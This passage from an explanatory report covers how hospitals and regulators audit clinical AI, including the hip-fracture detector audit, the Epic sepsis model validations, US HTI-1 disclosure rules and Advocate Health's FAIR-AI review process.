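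The intended use of a hip-fracture detector is to find fractures, while its intended impact might be quicker surgery or fewer unnecessary scans. The difference matters because hospitals that want different impacts will worry about different errors.

Mapping includes a *failure mode and effects analysis*, an engineering method in which people list in advance the ways a process could go wrong. The auditors score each failure on its severity, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect before it does harm, then combine the scores into a *risk priority number*. In the hip-fracture audit, a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death or an extreme loss of trust, and 1 meant no injury. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. The auditor left out detection because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures, so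 nearly all would have had the same score.

The risk score serves only to rank risks. Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark. One reason for caution is that engineers commonly multiply severity by frequency, so a fatal error every six months (4 × 1) scores the same as a harmless one several times a day (1 × 4). The framework partly addresses this by asking auditors to name outcomes that should never happen, comparable to operating on the wrong limb.

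### Three ways of looking for errors

Liu and colleagues define error broadly, counting both wrong outputs and correct ones that the software reached by a flawed method, because these suggest that errors will follow. Their example is a program that recognises skin cancer partly by the ink marks surgeons leave around suspicious moles.

In *exploratory error analysis*, the auditor examines every case the system got wrong and looks for what they have in common, using correct cases for comparison. The auditor also looks for surprising errors, such as a missed fracture that any doctor would spot. Heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the model can suggest ideas about the errors, although Ghassemi and her co-authors consider them unreliable as explanations of individual decisions.

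In *subgroup testing*, the auditor measures performance separately for different kinds of patients or images. Some groups are easy to define because hospitals already record details such as age and sex. Others depend on the clinical task, and someone may have to label hundreds of images before the test can start. An earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shows why this can be worth the effort. They tested a model that detects pneumothorax, or air around the lung that can make it collapse, on chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for images showing a chest drain and only 0.77 for the rest. Because a chest drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, the model performed best on patients whose doctors had already diagnosed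 it.

*Adversarial testing* means trying to make the system fail. The auditor might alter an image, simulate one, or collect real examples of the hardest cases. DeGrave and colleagues tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays this way and found that the position of the patient's shoulders and the letters marking left and right could mislead it. These tests may require access to the model, which hospitals often lack.

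### The hip-fracture detector

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) applied the method in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. Doctors fail to reach a diagnosis from the first X-ray in up to a tenth of suspected hip fractures, and they send those patients for more imaging. Only about a third of these patients turn out to have a fracture. Reading the first X-ray more accurately could avoid many scans and let surgeons operate sooner.

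The team had trained their model on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They tested it on 4,577 other images from the hospital's emergency patients, 640 of which showed fractures, and confirmed the diagnoses from surgical records, later scans and X-ray reports. Five radiologists using diagnostic screens read a sample of 400 images, half with fractures. The team also tested the model on 81 images from Stanford in California.

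On the sample of 400, the model had an AUC of 0.994 and the radiologists averaged 0.969. The comparison was a little artificial, because the radiologists were told only that the patients had come to an emergency department. Still, the model was better than every radiologist at both finding fractures and clearing healthy hips, and many developers would have stopped testing at that point.

To use such a model, a hospital also needs a threshold, the score above which the software reports a fracture. The team used the development data to choose 0.62, so that the model would find about 95% of fractures, as many as the best human reader. At that threshold, the model found 95.5% of fractures in the Adelaide sample but 75.0% at Stanford.

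The AUC at Stanford was still 0.98. Oakden-Rayner and the team wrote that they had no reasonable explanation for how a model could keep its AUC and lose so much sensitivity. This is mathematically possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every fracture at Stanford had scored half as much as in Adelaide but still more than every healthy hip, the AUC would be perfect and many fractures would fall below the 0.62 cutoff. Why the scores fell remains unexplained. Different X-ray machines are an obvious possible cause, but nobody tested that.

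The Stanford sample had only 40 fractures, so the 75% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The top of that range is still far below what a buyer would expect from the Adelaide results. When the team later looked for a better threshold, they had to lower it to 0.0001. A hospital couldn't guess that threshold, so it would need to test the model on its own patients before using it.

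The subgroup tests turned up nothing alarming. The model did slightly worse with patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. It also handled most types of fracture about as well as they did.

Then Oakden-Rayner looked one by one at the ten errors in the sample of 400. Several came from patients with unusual bones. After relabelling the whole sample, the team found six patients with severe deformities of the hip joint or with Paget's disease, which changes the structure of bone. The model was wrong about three of them, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. A standard table of results by age and sex would not have included this group.

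The model also missed a badly displaced fracture, which a human expert would be very unlikely to do. In heat maps, it seemed to rely on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck and make little use of the outer edge. In this patient, the broken pieces happened to line up so that the inner edge looked intact. The team offered this explanation only as a guess, since they had a single example.

These findings suggest that a hospital could set its own threshold and, if further monitoring confirmed the problem, keep the software away from patients with deformed hips. But staff would have to identify those patients before the X-ray reached the software. The system could automatically recognise and exclude hips with metal implants, which the model was never meant for. The missed displaced fracture is harder to plan for, because a doctor who has learned that the software is nearly always right may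 not look carefully at the rare image where it is obviously wrong.

This was close to an internal audit, because several of the researchers had helped to build the model. Oakden-Rayner had also helped to develop the audit method. They still published results that made the model look unready, and planned a randomised trial before any routine use.

### ChestLink and reports without a radiologist

The hip detector was meant to assist doctors, but ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, can write the report on its own when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence. Its mistakes are harder to detect because a radiologist may never look at the image.

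The most encouraging early evidence came in 2023 from Denmark, where researchers tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. They estimated that it could spare radiologists from reading up to 28% of normal X-rays, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Louis Plesner, who led the team, said they could not find a single major mistake.

The sample is too small for this result to be very reassuring. The software could have cleared at most about 430 of these X-rays, and finding no major mistakes among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, 45,000 of them normal, and the software clears 28% of the normal ones, or 12,600. If 0.7% of those were major mistakes, it would wrongly clear about 88 patients a year. The true number may well be zero or close to it, but finding out would take a much bigger study.

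University Hospital Birmingham, where Liu has also worked, now has a "medical algorithmic audit lead", the radiologist Aditya Kale. According to *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on Oxipit's website, Kale led the largest retrospective British study of ChestLink. The team compared the software's classifications with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays, 37,048 of which the clinicians had considered normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The team used a separate language program to sort the reports because there were too many to reread by hand.

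Sorting the reports with a language program makes a very large comparison possible, but it adds another source of error. If ChestLink and the sorted report disagree, the mistake may be ChestLink's, the clinician's or the language program's. An auditor has to go back to the image to find out, so exploratory error analysis is still necessary. ChestLink and the report can also agree and both be wrong, if the software and the clinician missed the same small tumour.

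Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) combined a silent trial with a failure analysis in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. In a silent trial, software processes new patients' images as they arrive, but its output does not affect their care. Auditors can therefore observe the software under current conditions, which they can't do with stored images, without putting anyone at risk.

Oxipit (2025) says that the UK's rules on medical radiation do not permit hospitals to use such software autonomously unless a radiologist can sign off the automatic report and the hospital has robust quality assurance. Oxipit has an obvious interest in a loose reading of those conditions. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists the lack of an accountability framework for errors among the obstacles to autonomous use in the UK. It also questions what "normal" means, since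 a healed rib fracture might be irrelevant to one doctor but important to another who suspects abuse.

### Audits of generative models

Obermeyer and colleagues published their study in 2019, and the hip study appeared in 2022. Newer systems can answer questions about an image in fluent prose, and auditors have begun to find similar faults in them.

In November 2026, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* audited five openly available models that read chest X-rays and answer questions about them. The auditors asked 6,048 questions and chose the images so that different demographic groups had the same mix of diseases. Otherwise, a model might seem worse for older patients only because they had more of the diseases it identified less accurately. Some models with competitive overall accuracy missed pneumothorax while explaining their answers fluently.

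The auditors then tested possible explanations for the failure. Rewording the question did not help, and neither did using a model ten times larger. The failure also appeared in another dataset, where radiologists had outlined the disease by hand, so mislabelled images could not explain it. The models gave their wrong answers with high confidence, so a hospital could not have caught these errors by asking for a second opinion whenever a model's confidence was low.

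Finally, the auditors trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity and found that it could detect pneumothorax. The internal signal was rather weak, but part of the problem was that information already in the models did not reach their answers. Developers may therefore be able to fix some of the problem without new images. Auditors can identify this kind of fault only with access to a model's internals, which vendors of commercial models rarely allow.

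These models were fairly small, and the leading commercial ones are much more capable, but *ClinEdge* (2026), published a month earlier, reports failures in leading models too. Clinicians gave them difficult cases from real patients, wrote an analysis of every failing response and sorted the results into 18 failure modes. This is exploratory error analysis on a larger scale. Some failures, such as missed hairline fractures, would have been familiar to Oakden-Rayner. Others are specific to conversational systems, such as inconsistent answers, answers that depended on the format of the question, and a response that wrongly stated that no CT scan had been uploaded.

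The clinicians chose these cases because they were hard, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate how often a model would fail on ordinary patients. But its auditors can use them as a list of failures to look for in the mapping stage.

An AI scribe, which drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation, would need a somewhat different audit. There is no single correct note, so the auditors would first have to define an error, which might include a drug that nobody mentioned or an allergy that the patient mentioned but the note omits. They could then compare notes with recordings, with separate results for patients who speak with a strong accent or through an interpreter. The hospital would have to keep some recordings for this comparison, though it might prefer to delete them for privacy.

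### Small groups and missing data

The finding about deformed hips rests on three errors in six patients, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Oakden-Rayner also found the group by looking at the errors, which makes its error rate look worse than it would in a fresh sample. Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads that should be confirmed in a larger sample.

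Small groups can also hide real problems, which is probably more dangerous. Suppose the model misjudged 10% of patients with some rare condition, four times its overall rate. An auditor who checked six such patients would have a 53% chance of seeing no errors. The hip study's reassuring subgroup results include one for six fractures just below the hip joint and another for nine subtle fractures. Samples this small should give a hospital very little confidence about either type.

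The hip team could not get data on race or ethnicity in Adelaide, so they could not run the comparison by race that revealed bias in the care score. Obermeyer and colleagues had such data but could not publish it, because it came from confidential medical records. They instead released their code with an artificial dataset, which lets other researchers check the method but not the result.

Liu and colleagues think that auditors can get most of what they need by submitting new cases to the software and seeing its outputs, and that developers should provide a way to do this. They consider access to the full training data a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on that data and still perform badly elsewhere. A datasheet describing the data is often enough to suggest which patients the model might work poorly for.

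Correct diagnoses are often harder to get. The hip team followed patients for at least six months to find out who had a fracture. Hospitals don't routinely collect that information once a tool is in daily use, so auditors have to rely on incident reports and staff complaints, which mostly cover errors that somebody noticed.

### Deciding which errors matter

An auditor can measure a model's errors without knowing how many are too many. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how nearly equal a model's results must be across groups, but suggest only that the field could develop standards, as safety engineers have. Liu and colleagues leave that limit to each clinical setting. They recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the tool, so that nobody has to argue about it during a crisis.

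One way to set such a minimum would be to compare the tool with doctors. But hospitals don't routinely measure how accurate their doctors are, outside a few areas such as Britain's screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease. Restricting a tool to the patients it handles well can also be unfair. If the software speeds up care, excluding patients with deformed hips will make them wait longer than everyone else.

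If the Stanford results held for 1,000 hips from an emergency department, 140 of them fractured, as in Adelaide, the hip detector would miss 35 fractures and raise no false alarms at its original threshold. At the much lower threshold, it would miss about four but wrongly flag around 105 healthy hips. Most patients would probably accept 105 unnecessary scans to find 31 more fractures, but a hospital with one busy scanner might hesitate. The severity scores in a failure analysis are supposed to capture such judgements, but they depend on who is present when the auditors assign them.

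## Checking vendors' claims about their models

A hospital choosing an AI tool usually has to start from the vendor's own accuracy figures. Hundreds of American hospitals started from such figures with a program for predicting sepsis. About three years after the program went on the market, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it worked much less well on their patients than its maker had claimed. The US government later required vendors to tell hospitals more about such programs, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

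### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the electronic health record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that software, so existing customers could adopt the model without looking for another supplier. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It is proprietary, which limited what outsiders could learn about it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

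In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with outcomes from 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

The researchers also worked out what would happen if every score of 6 or more set off an alert, which was within the range of thresholds that Epic recommended. For every 1,000 hospital stays, their results come to roughly this:

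- 66 patients had sepsis.
- The model flagged 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis and 159 did not.
- The model missed the other 44 patients with sepsis, or two-thirds of them.
- About 5 of the 22 had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert might have changed their care. The other 17 got antibiotics in time anyway.

Flagging 181 patients at random would have caught about 12 of the 66, so the model did better than chance. If a nurse spent ten minutes checking each flagged patient, the checks would take about 30 hours per 1,000 stays, or six hours for each of the five patients the model might help. Sepsis is deadly enough that some hospitals would accept this. But this estimate holds only if each patient sets off just one alert and nurses keep taking alerts seriously when seven out of eight are false. Staff might also worry less about the 44 patients with sepsis whom the model did not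 flag.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If that tuning means choosing a better threshold, the objection is weak, because a different threshold would leave the AUC at 0.63.

The definition of sepsis explains more of the difference between Epic's results and the study's. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and they are a poor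 guide to the hour sepsis began. If a patient became septic on Tuesday and the score rose on Thursday, a test based on billing codes could count that as a successful prediction.

The original model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order looks accurate in a test, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

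Epic and the Michigan researchers may therefore both have calculated their figures correctly. A hospital that read "0.83" in Epic's documents also needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis and whether the scores came early enough to be useful. Later tests at other hospitals gave very mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the original model.

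### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different technique, gradient-boosted trees, in which many small decision trees each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

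The new version was better at every site and on every measure. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With each model's threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. A hospital using the new version would therefore get roughly half as many alerts for the same number of detected cases. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so its figures were fairly accurate this time.

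The results still varied a lot between sites, as the table shows.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer. The hip-fracture detector had the same problem when it moved from Adelaide to Stanford. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the sepsis model is probably better at detecting sepsis in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital, whose illness tends to be more complicated. Michigan and Oregon had more patients who developed sepsis in hospital.

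The last row of the table affects how to read the model's 60% sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a complete blood count, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers followed this advice and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This was reasonable, but it means the 60% applies only to the remaining cases. At Michigan, where the rule removed 30% of all cases, the model flagged only about 42% of sepsis patients before onset, which a manager who read "60% sensitivity" in a brochure would be unlikely to guess.

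The AUC also depends on whether researchers assess the model by hospital visit or by individual score. At Michigan it was 0.82 when they judged each visit as a whole, but 0.75 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. With the second method, staff would have to respond to 69 alerts to find one case. Both figures are legitimate, but the first suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch during their stay, while the second suits one that wants to use alerts to send a nurse to the bedside immediately.

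The test is also partly circular. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which would help make the alert look correct. This effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched models. The researchers also found no sign that the model was unusually inaccurate for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. But they did not study whether the model saved lives, and all four sites had first adjusted it to their own patients, so a hospital that skips this step can't rely on the results.

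This test appeared in February 2026, about four years after Epic released the new version. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using that version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version four years after the Michigan study.

### What HTI-1 requires vendors to disclose

In 2021 no federal rule required Epic to tell hospitals how it had developed and tested the model. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, introduced such a requirement in a regulation called HTI-1, finalised in late 2023.

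ONC runs a certification programme for health record software. Vendors join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so a condition of certification affects nearly all of them.

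HTI-1 covers "predictive decision support interventions", which are tools that use relationships learned from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation or similar output. Examples include sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores. A fixed rule written by experts, such as "alert if the temperature is above 39°C", is not predictive in this sense, and a shorter list of requirements applies to it. The vendor of the certified software is responsible only for tools it supplies as part of that software. If a hospital buys a program from another company to use with the record and makes the connection itself, the record vendor does not have to describe that program.

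Since January 2025, vendors have had to provide 31 pieces of information, called *source attributes*, about each predictive tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describe what they include:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- what it produces, what it is for, which patients it is meant for, and which uses are out of scope;
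- what data the developer trained and tested it on, and whether it uses information such as race or social circumstances;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed;
- its known risks and limits, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

The software must show its users this information in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. A doctor or a member of a hospital's AI committee can therefore read it, but the rule gives patients and outside researchers no right to see it. Vendors must also manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish a summary of how they do so.

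With this information, a careful buyer might have become suspicious of the original Epic model. Seeing antibiotics among the inputs would have been a good reason to ask whether the alert came before or after the doctor's decision. But HTI-1 sets no minimum accuracy and does not require anyone outside the company to test the tool. If no external test exists, the vendor can say the information is unavailable. Certification checks only whether the software displays the attributes, and nobody recalculates the AUC. Epic could have complied by entering "0.76 to 0.83" in the performance field.

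### The Coalition for Health AI's model card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published a draft model card in late 2024, shortly before vendors had to comply with HTI-1. CHAI is a non-profit association of health systems and technology companies that develops voluntary guidelines for AI in healthcare. It designed the card partly to help vendors meet the rule, so the card covers much of the same information. The card has fields for the developer, intended use, training data, known risks and source of funding.

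The CHAI card is more demanding about results. In separate sections for usefulness, fairness and safety, the developer states the goal, the measure and the result, describes the test data, and explains why the test was suitable. For a sepsis model, the developer would have to explain why billing codes were a good enough definition of sepsis, which is harder than entering a number. The card is also meant for health AI in general, including generative tools and products that vendors sell separately from the electronic health record.

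The CHAI card's main weakness is that vendors can decline to fill it in. The only risk in doing so is that a customer will ask why, whereas a vendor that withholds source attributes under HTI-1 could lose its certification and, with it, most of its hospital customers. In both cases the vendor describes its own product, so a hospital has to trust the figures or run its own tests.

### The end of the federal requirement

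In December 2025, when the requirement was not quite a year old, ONC proposed to abolish it. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. In its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC said one of the revisions would "fully remove" the requirements for AI model cards, its term for the source attributes.

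ONC's case rests on three points:

- Clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* says that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.
- The cost of compliance discouraged investment. The removal also fits the White House's policy of deregulating AI.
- Other federal rules already deal with unsafe or unfair algorithms, namely the review of medical devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a rule against discrimination in healthcare.

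Most commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. The California Attorney General (2026) also wrote to ONC to oppose the removal and compared the card to a nutrition label. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) criticized the government for weakening oversight when it should be strengthening it.

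The opponents have the better argument about readers. A nurse on a night shift has no time to read about training data, but a purchasing committee may need to read the card only once, before it signs a contract. Counts of how often clinicians open the card therefore don't measure whether committees use it. The opponents would have a stronger case, though, if they could point to hospitals that had rejected or restricted a tool because of its card. The requirement has been in force for less than two years, so there has been little time to collect such evidence.

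ONC's claim that other rules fill the gap is less convincing. Many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. The rule against discrimination applies to the hospital, which must make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Removing the source attributes makes this rule harder to follow, because a hospital can do both much more easily when the vendor has to list the tool's inputs.

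ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It dropped many of its other plans and removed 14 criteria instead of 34, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still removed the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of electronic health record systems, welcomed the rule in general terms without mentioning model cards. The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, so we can't work out from that figure how much the cards cost vendors.

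Vendors have to provide the 31 attributes until the changes take effect on 28 December 2026. After that, a hospital can get them only if the vendor chooses to provide them or a contract requires it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital that relies on one company for its entire record system is in a much weaker position than it was under the federal rule, which gave it the same information as everyone else.

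### When the buyer checks

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, recently found problems with its AI vendors that a label would not have revealed. Its WISeR pilot uses AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors within three months, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

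In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the share to 84%. The reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. We can't treat all of these as mistakes, because the software may be right to pass a doubtful request to a person. But anyone can now ask why the difference was so large. Medicare could find such problems because it collected data on actual decisions, but it did not tell the public about its compliance demands. Outsiders learned of them only because a group went to court.

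### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Accuracy figures are harder to interpret for generative AI because there are many ways to count errors in a paragraph of text. The Dallas company Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company over how it advertised the software's accuracy.

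Pieces had claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement the AI produces. The two limits are equal, so a reader would need the company's definitions to know how "critical" differs from "severe".

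The attorney general alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate", that they might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety, and that Pieces might have broken the state's consumer protection law. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Texas did not publish its own error rate, and no court ruled on the dispute.

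The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", and Pieces says that it involved no payment. It lasts five years, although the attorney general can end it after one year if the company asks. Its terms concern what Pieces tells other people:

- If Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it has to state clearly what the measure means and how it calculated the result.
- Alternatively, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains, it can have an independent auditor substantiate the claim.
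- It has to tell its customers about the product's known limitations and about uses that could harm people.

Pieces can therefore comply by explaining its figure, without anyone else checking it. The explanation is still useful, because a hospital can't judge the claim without knowing how the company calculated the rate. Hypothetically, the company might have divided the number of severe errors by the number of summaries, which would mean that at most one summary in 100,000 contains such an error. If it instead divided by the number of individual statements, and a typical summary contains 30 of them, the same rate would allow a severe error in about one summary in 3,300.

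Even with a full explanation, the hospital would have to trust the company's count. An auditor could check it, but confirming such a low rate would take a lot of reading. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years' work for one person. Pieces had generated over 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a review, but few hospitals could pay for one.

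Hospitals could instead ask vendors for a more modest claim that is practical to check. Reviewers could read 3,000 summaries in about 250 hours. If they found no severe errors, and would have noticed any that were there, the hospital could be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below about 1 in 1,000.

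## How a health system reviews and monitors its AI tools

Once a hospital has a vendor's figures, it still has to decide whether to use the tool, on which patients and under what conditions, and it has to notice if the tool stops working. Advocate Health, a large health system in the American Southeast and Midwest, has a process for this called FAIR-AI. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in enough detail for another hospital to copy most of it.

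### How Advocate Health developed FAIR-AI

The team, mostly from Advocate Health and Wake Forest University School of Medicine, began with what they describe as a pragmatic rather than systematic search of published guidance. In March and April 2024 they interviewed 23 people from the health system: executives, risk and legal staff, developers, clinicians and five patients. The interviewees wanted a human involved in every medical decision that used AI. Several worried that a slow, bureaucratic review would leave the health system behind its competitors. Finally, 33 specialists met for half a day to work on a draft.

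This is a sensible way to design a process that staff will accept, but it doesn't test whether the process works. Wells and colleagues report one result from actual use, that reviewers rated about half of the AI tools low risk. They don't say how many tools that was, or whether two reviewers would rate the same tool alike, though they expect to reword some questions to make ratings more consistent.

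Before a health system can start reviewing its AI tools, its leaders must endorse a set of principles, and someone trained in data science must be accountable for the reviews. The system also needs a committee with the authority to refuse a tool, and an inventory of all its AI. AstraZeneca's auditors had to work without such an inventory.

### From request to risk rating

Each tool has a "business owner", the leader responsible for deploying it. If the tool is clinical, the owner must be a clinical leader. The owner fills in an intake form covering the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst case, the evidence and any FDA approval.

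FAIR-AI covers office software as well as clinical tools. It leaves out simple scores that users can check themselves, physical devices with built-in AI, and research that has ethics approval and patients' consent.

A data scientist then goes through ten screening questions. Could the tool cause more than minor harm, or damage patients' trust? Does it use characteristics such as race or religion, or could its decisions differ between such groups? Does it involve birth, death or consent? Other questions cover sensitive data, such as recordings and genetic information, and whether users might be unable to understand the output. The tool is low risk only if every answer is no.

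If any answer is yes, the data scientist and the owner answer up to 16 further questions in an in-depth review. A single "high" answer makes the whole tool high risk. The FAIR-AI team chose not to add up scores because a total can hide one serious problem, which is a weakness of the risk priority numbers in the hip-fracture audit.

Missing evidence also counts against a tool. It is high risk if nobody can show that it performs well in all the important groups of patients, or if the hospital would need to test it locally first. The need for local testing alone would probably have made the original Epic sepsis model high risk when it came out, since it had no track record at other hospitals.

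### An AI scribe goes through the review

In this invented example, a health system wants an AI scribe to record its family doctors' consultations and draft notes for them to correct and sign. The scribe's owner is the head of primary care, who hopes doctors will spend fewer evenings on paperwork. In the worst case, a note contains the wrong dose of a drug and the doctor signs it without noticing. That possible harm is enough for the scribe to fail the screening, and so is the fact that it records people.

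The table paraphrases some of the in-depth questions.

| Question | Answer for the invented scribe | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Could the harm be significant? | Yes, a wrong dose could injure a patient | High |
| Does the workflow control the risk adequately? | Yes, a doctor reads and signs every note | Moderate |
| Does it work well for all key groups? | Unknown: the vendor has no results for patients who use an interpreter | High |
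| Does it record people without their knowledge? | No, the doctor asks first | Moderate |
| Is the outside evidence good enough to skip a local test? | No, the vendor tested it only in specialist clinics | High |
| Does it act without human review? | No | Moderate |
| Does it handle sensitive data? | Yes, recordings of patients | High |

Even if the vendor supplied the missing test results, the scribe would still be high risk, because these rules give that rating to any tool that records people. A high rating sends the tool to the AI governance committee, which can approve it under high-risk conditions, limit it to a pilot or research study, or refuse it.

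A pilot seems best here. Twenty doctors could use the scribe for three months while other staff audit a sample of its notes, including some from consultations with interpreters. Wells and colleagues found that many tools need further research or a pilot, at considerable cost to the health system or the vendor. They also want reviewers to be able to reject requests with inadequate documents, because otherwise reviewers end up searching for the evidence themselves.

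### Labels and attestations

If the committee approves the scribe, the data scientists and the owner write a *Safe AI Plan*. Because the tool is high risk, its users must get regular training and an *AI Label*, which briefly describes the tool and summarizes the review. Unlike a vendor's model card, which describes the product in general, the label can include what the health system itself found. For example, doctors might learn from it that the scribe's notes leave out more when a consultation goes through an interpreter.

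Every deployed tool, whatever its rating, also needs a monitoring plan. At regular intervals the owner attests that:

- people still use the tool only as approved;
- the data and the surrounding work have not changed substantially;
- the expected benefits have appeared;
- nobody has identified unforeseen risks;
- no new regulation raises concerns.

If the review found specific risks, the owner must also explain how to check each one, with measurements where they apply.

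Attestations take little work, which matters to a health system with hundreds of tools. But the owner is the person who asked for the tool, and can truthfully attest that nobody has identified a new risk even if nobody has looked. The head of primary care could sign in good faith while the scribe was leaving out allergies. For high-risk tools, it would be safer for the data scientists to measure performance and for the owner to sign only after seeing the results.

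### Three ways to organise oversight

FAIR-AI assumes that a health system has data scientists and a committee. The framework in the preprint *From Principles to Practice* also covers organisations with fewer resources. The preprint's supplement, *AI healthcare governance framework*, sets out three options.

| Digital capacity | Who reviews a tool | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mature | A dedicated AI committee, with an operations group for daily work and advisers on call | The committee, which reports to executives or the board |
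| Developing | An existing committee, such as the one for digital health | A body that the organisation designates, such as its executive group |
| Limited | Existing departments, each checking its own part, with one coordinator | Less clear: departments sign off their parts and the coordinator records a recommendation |

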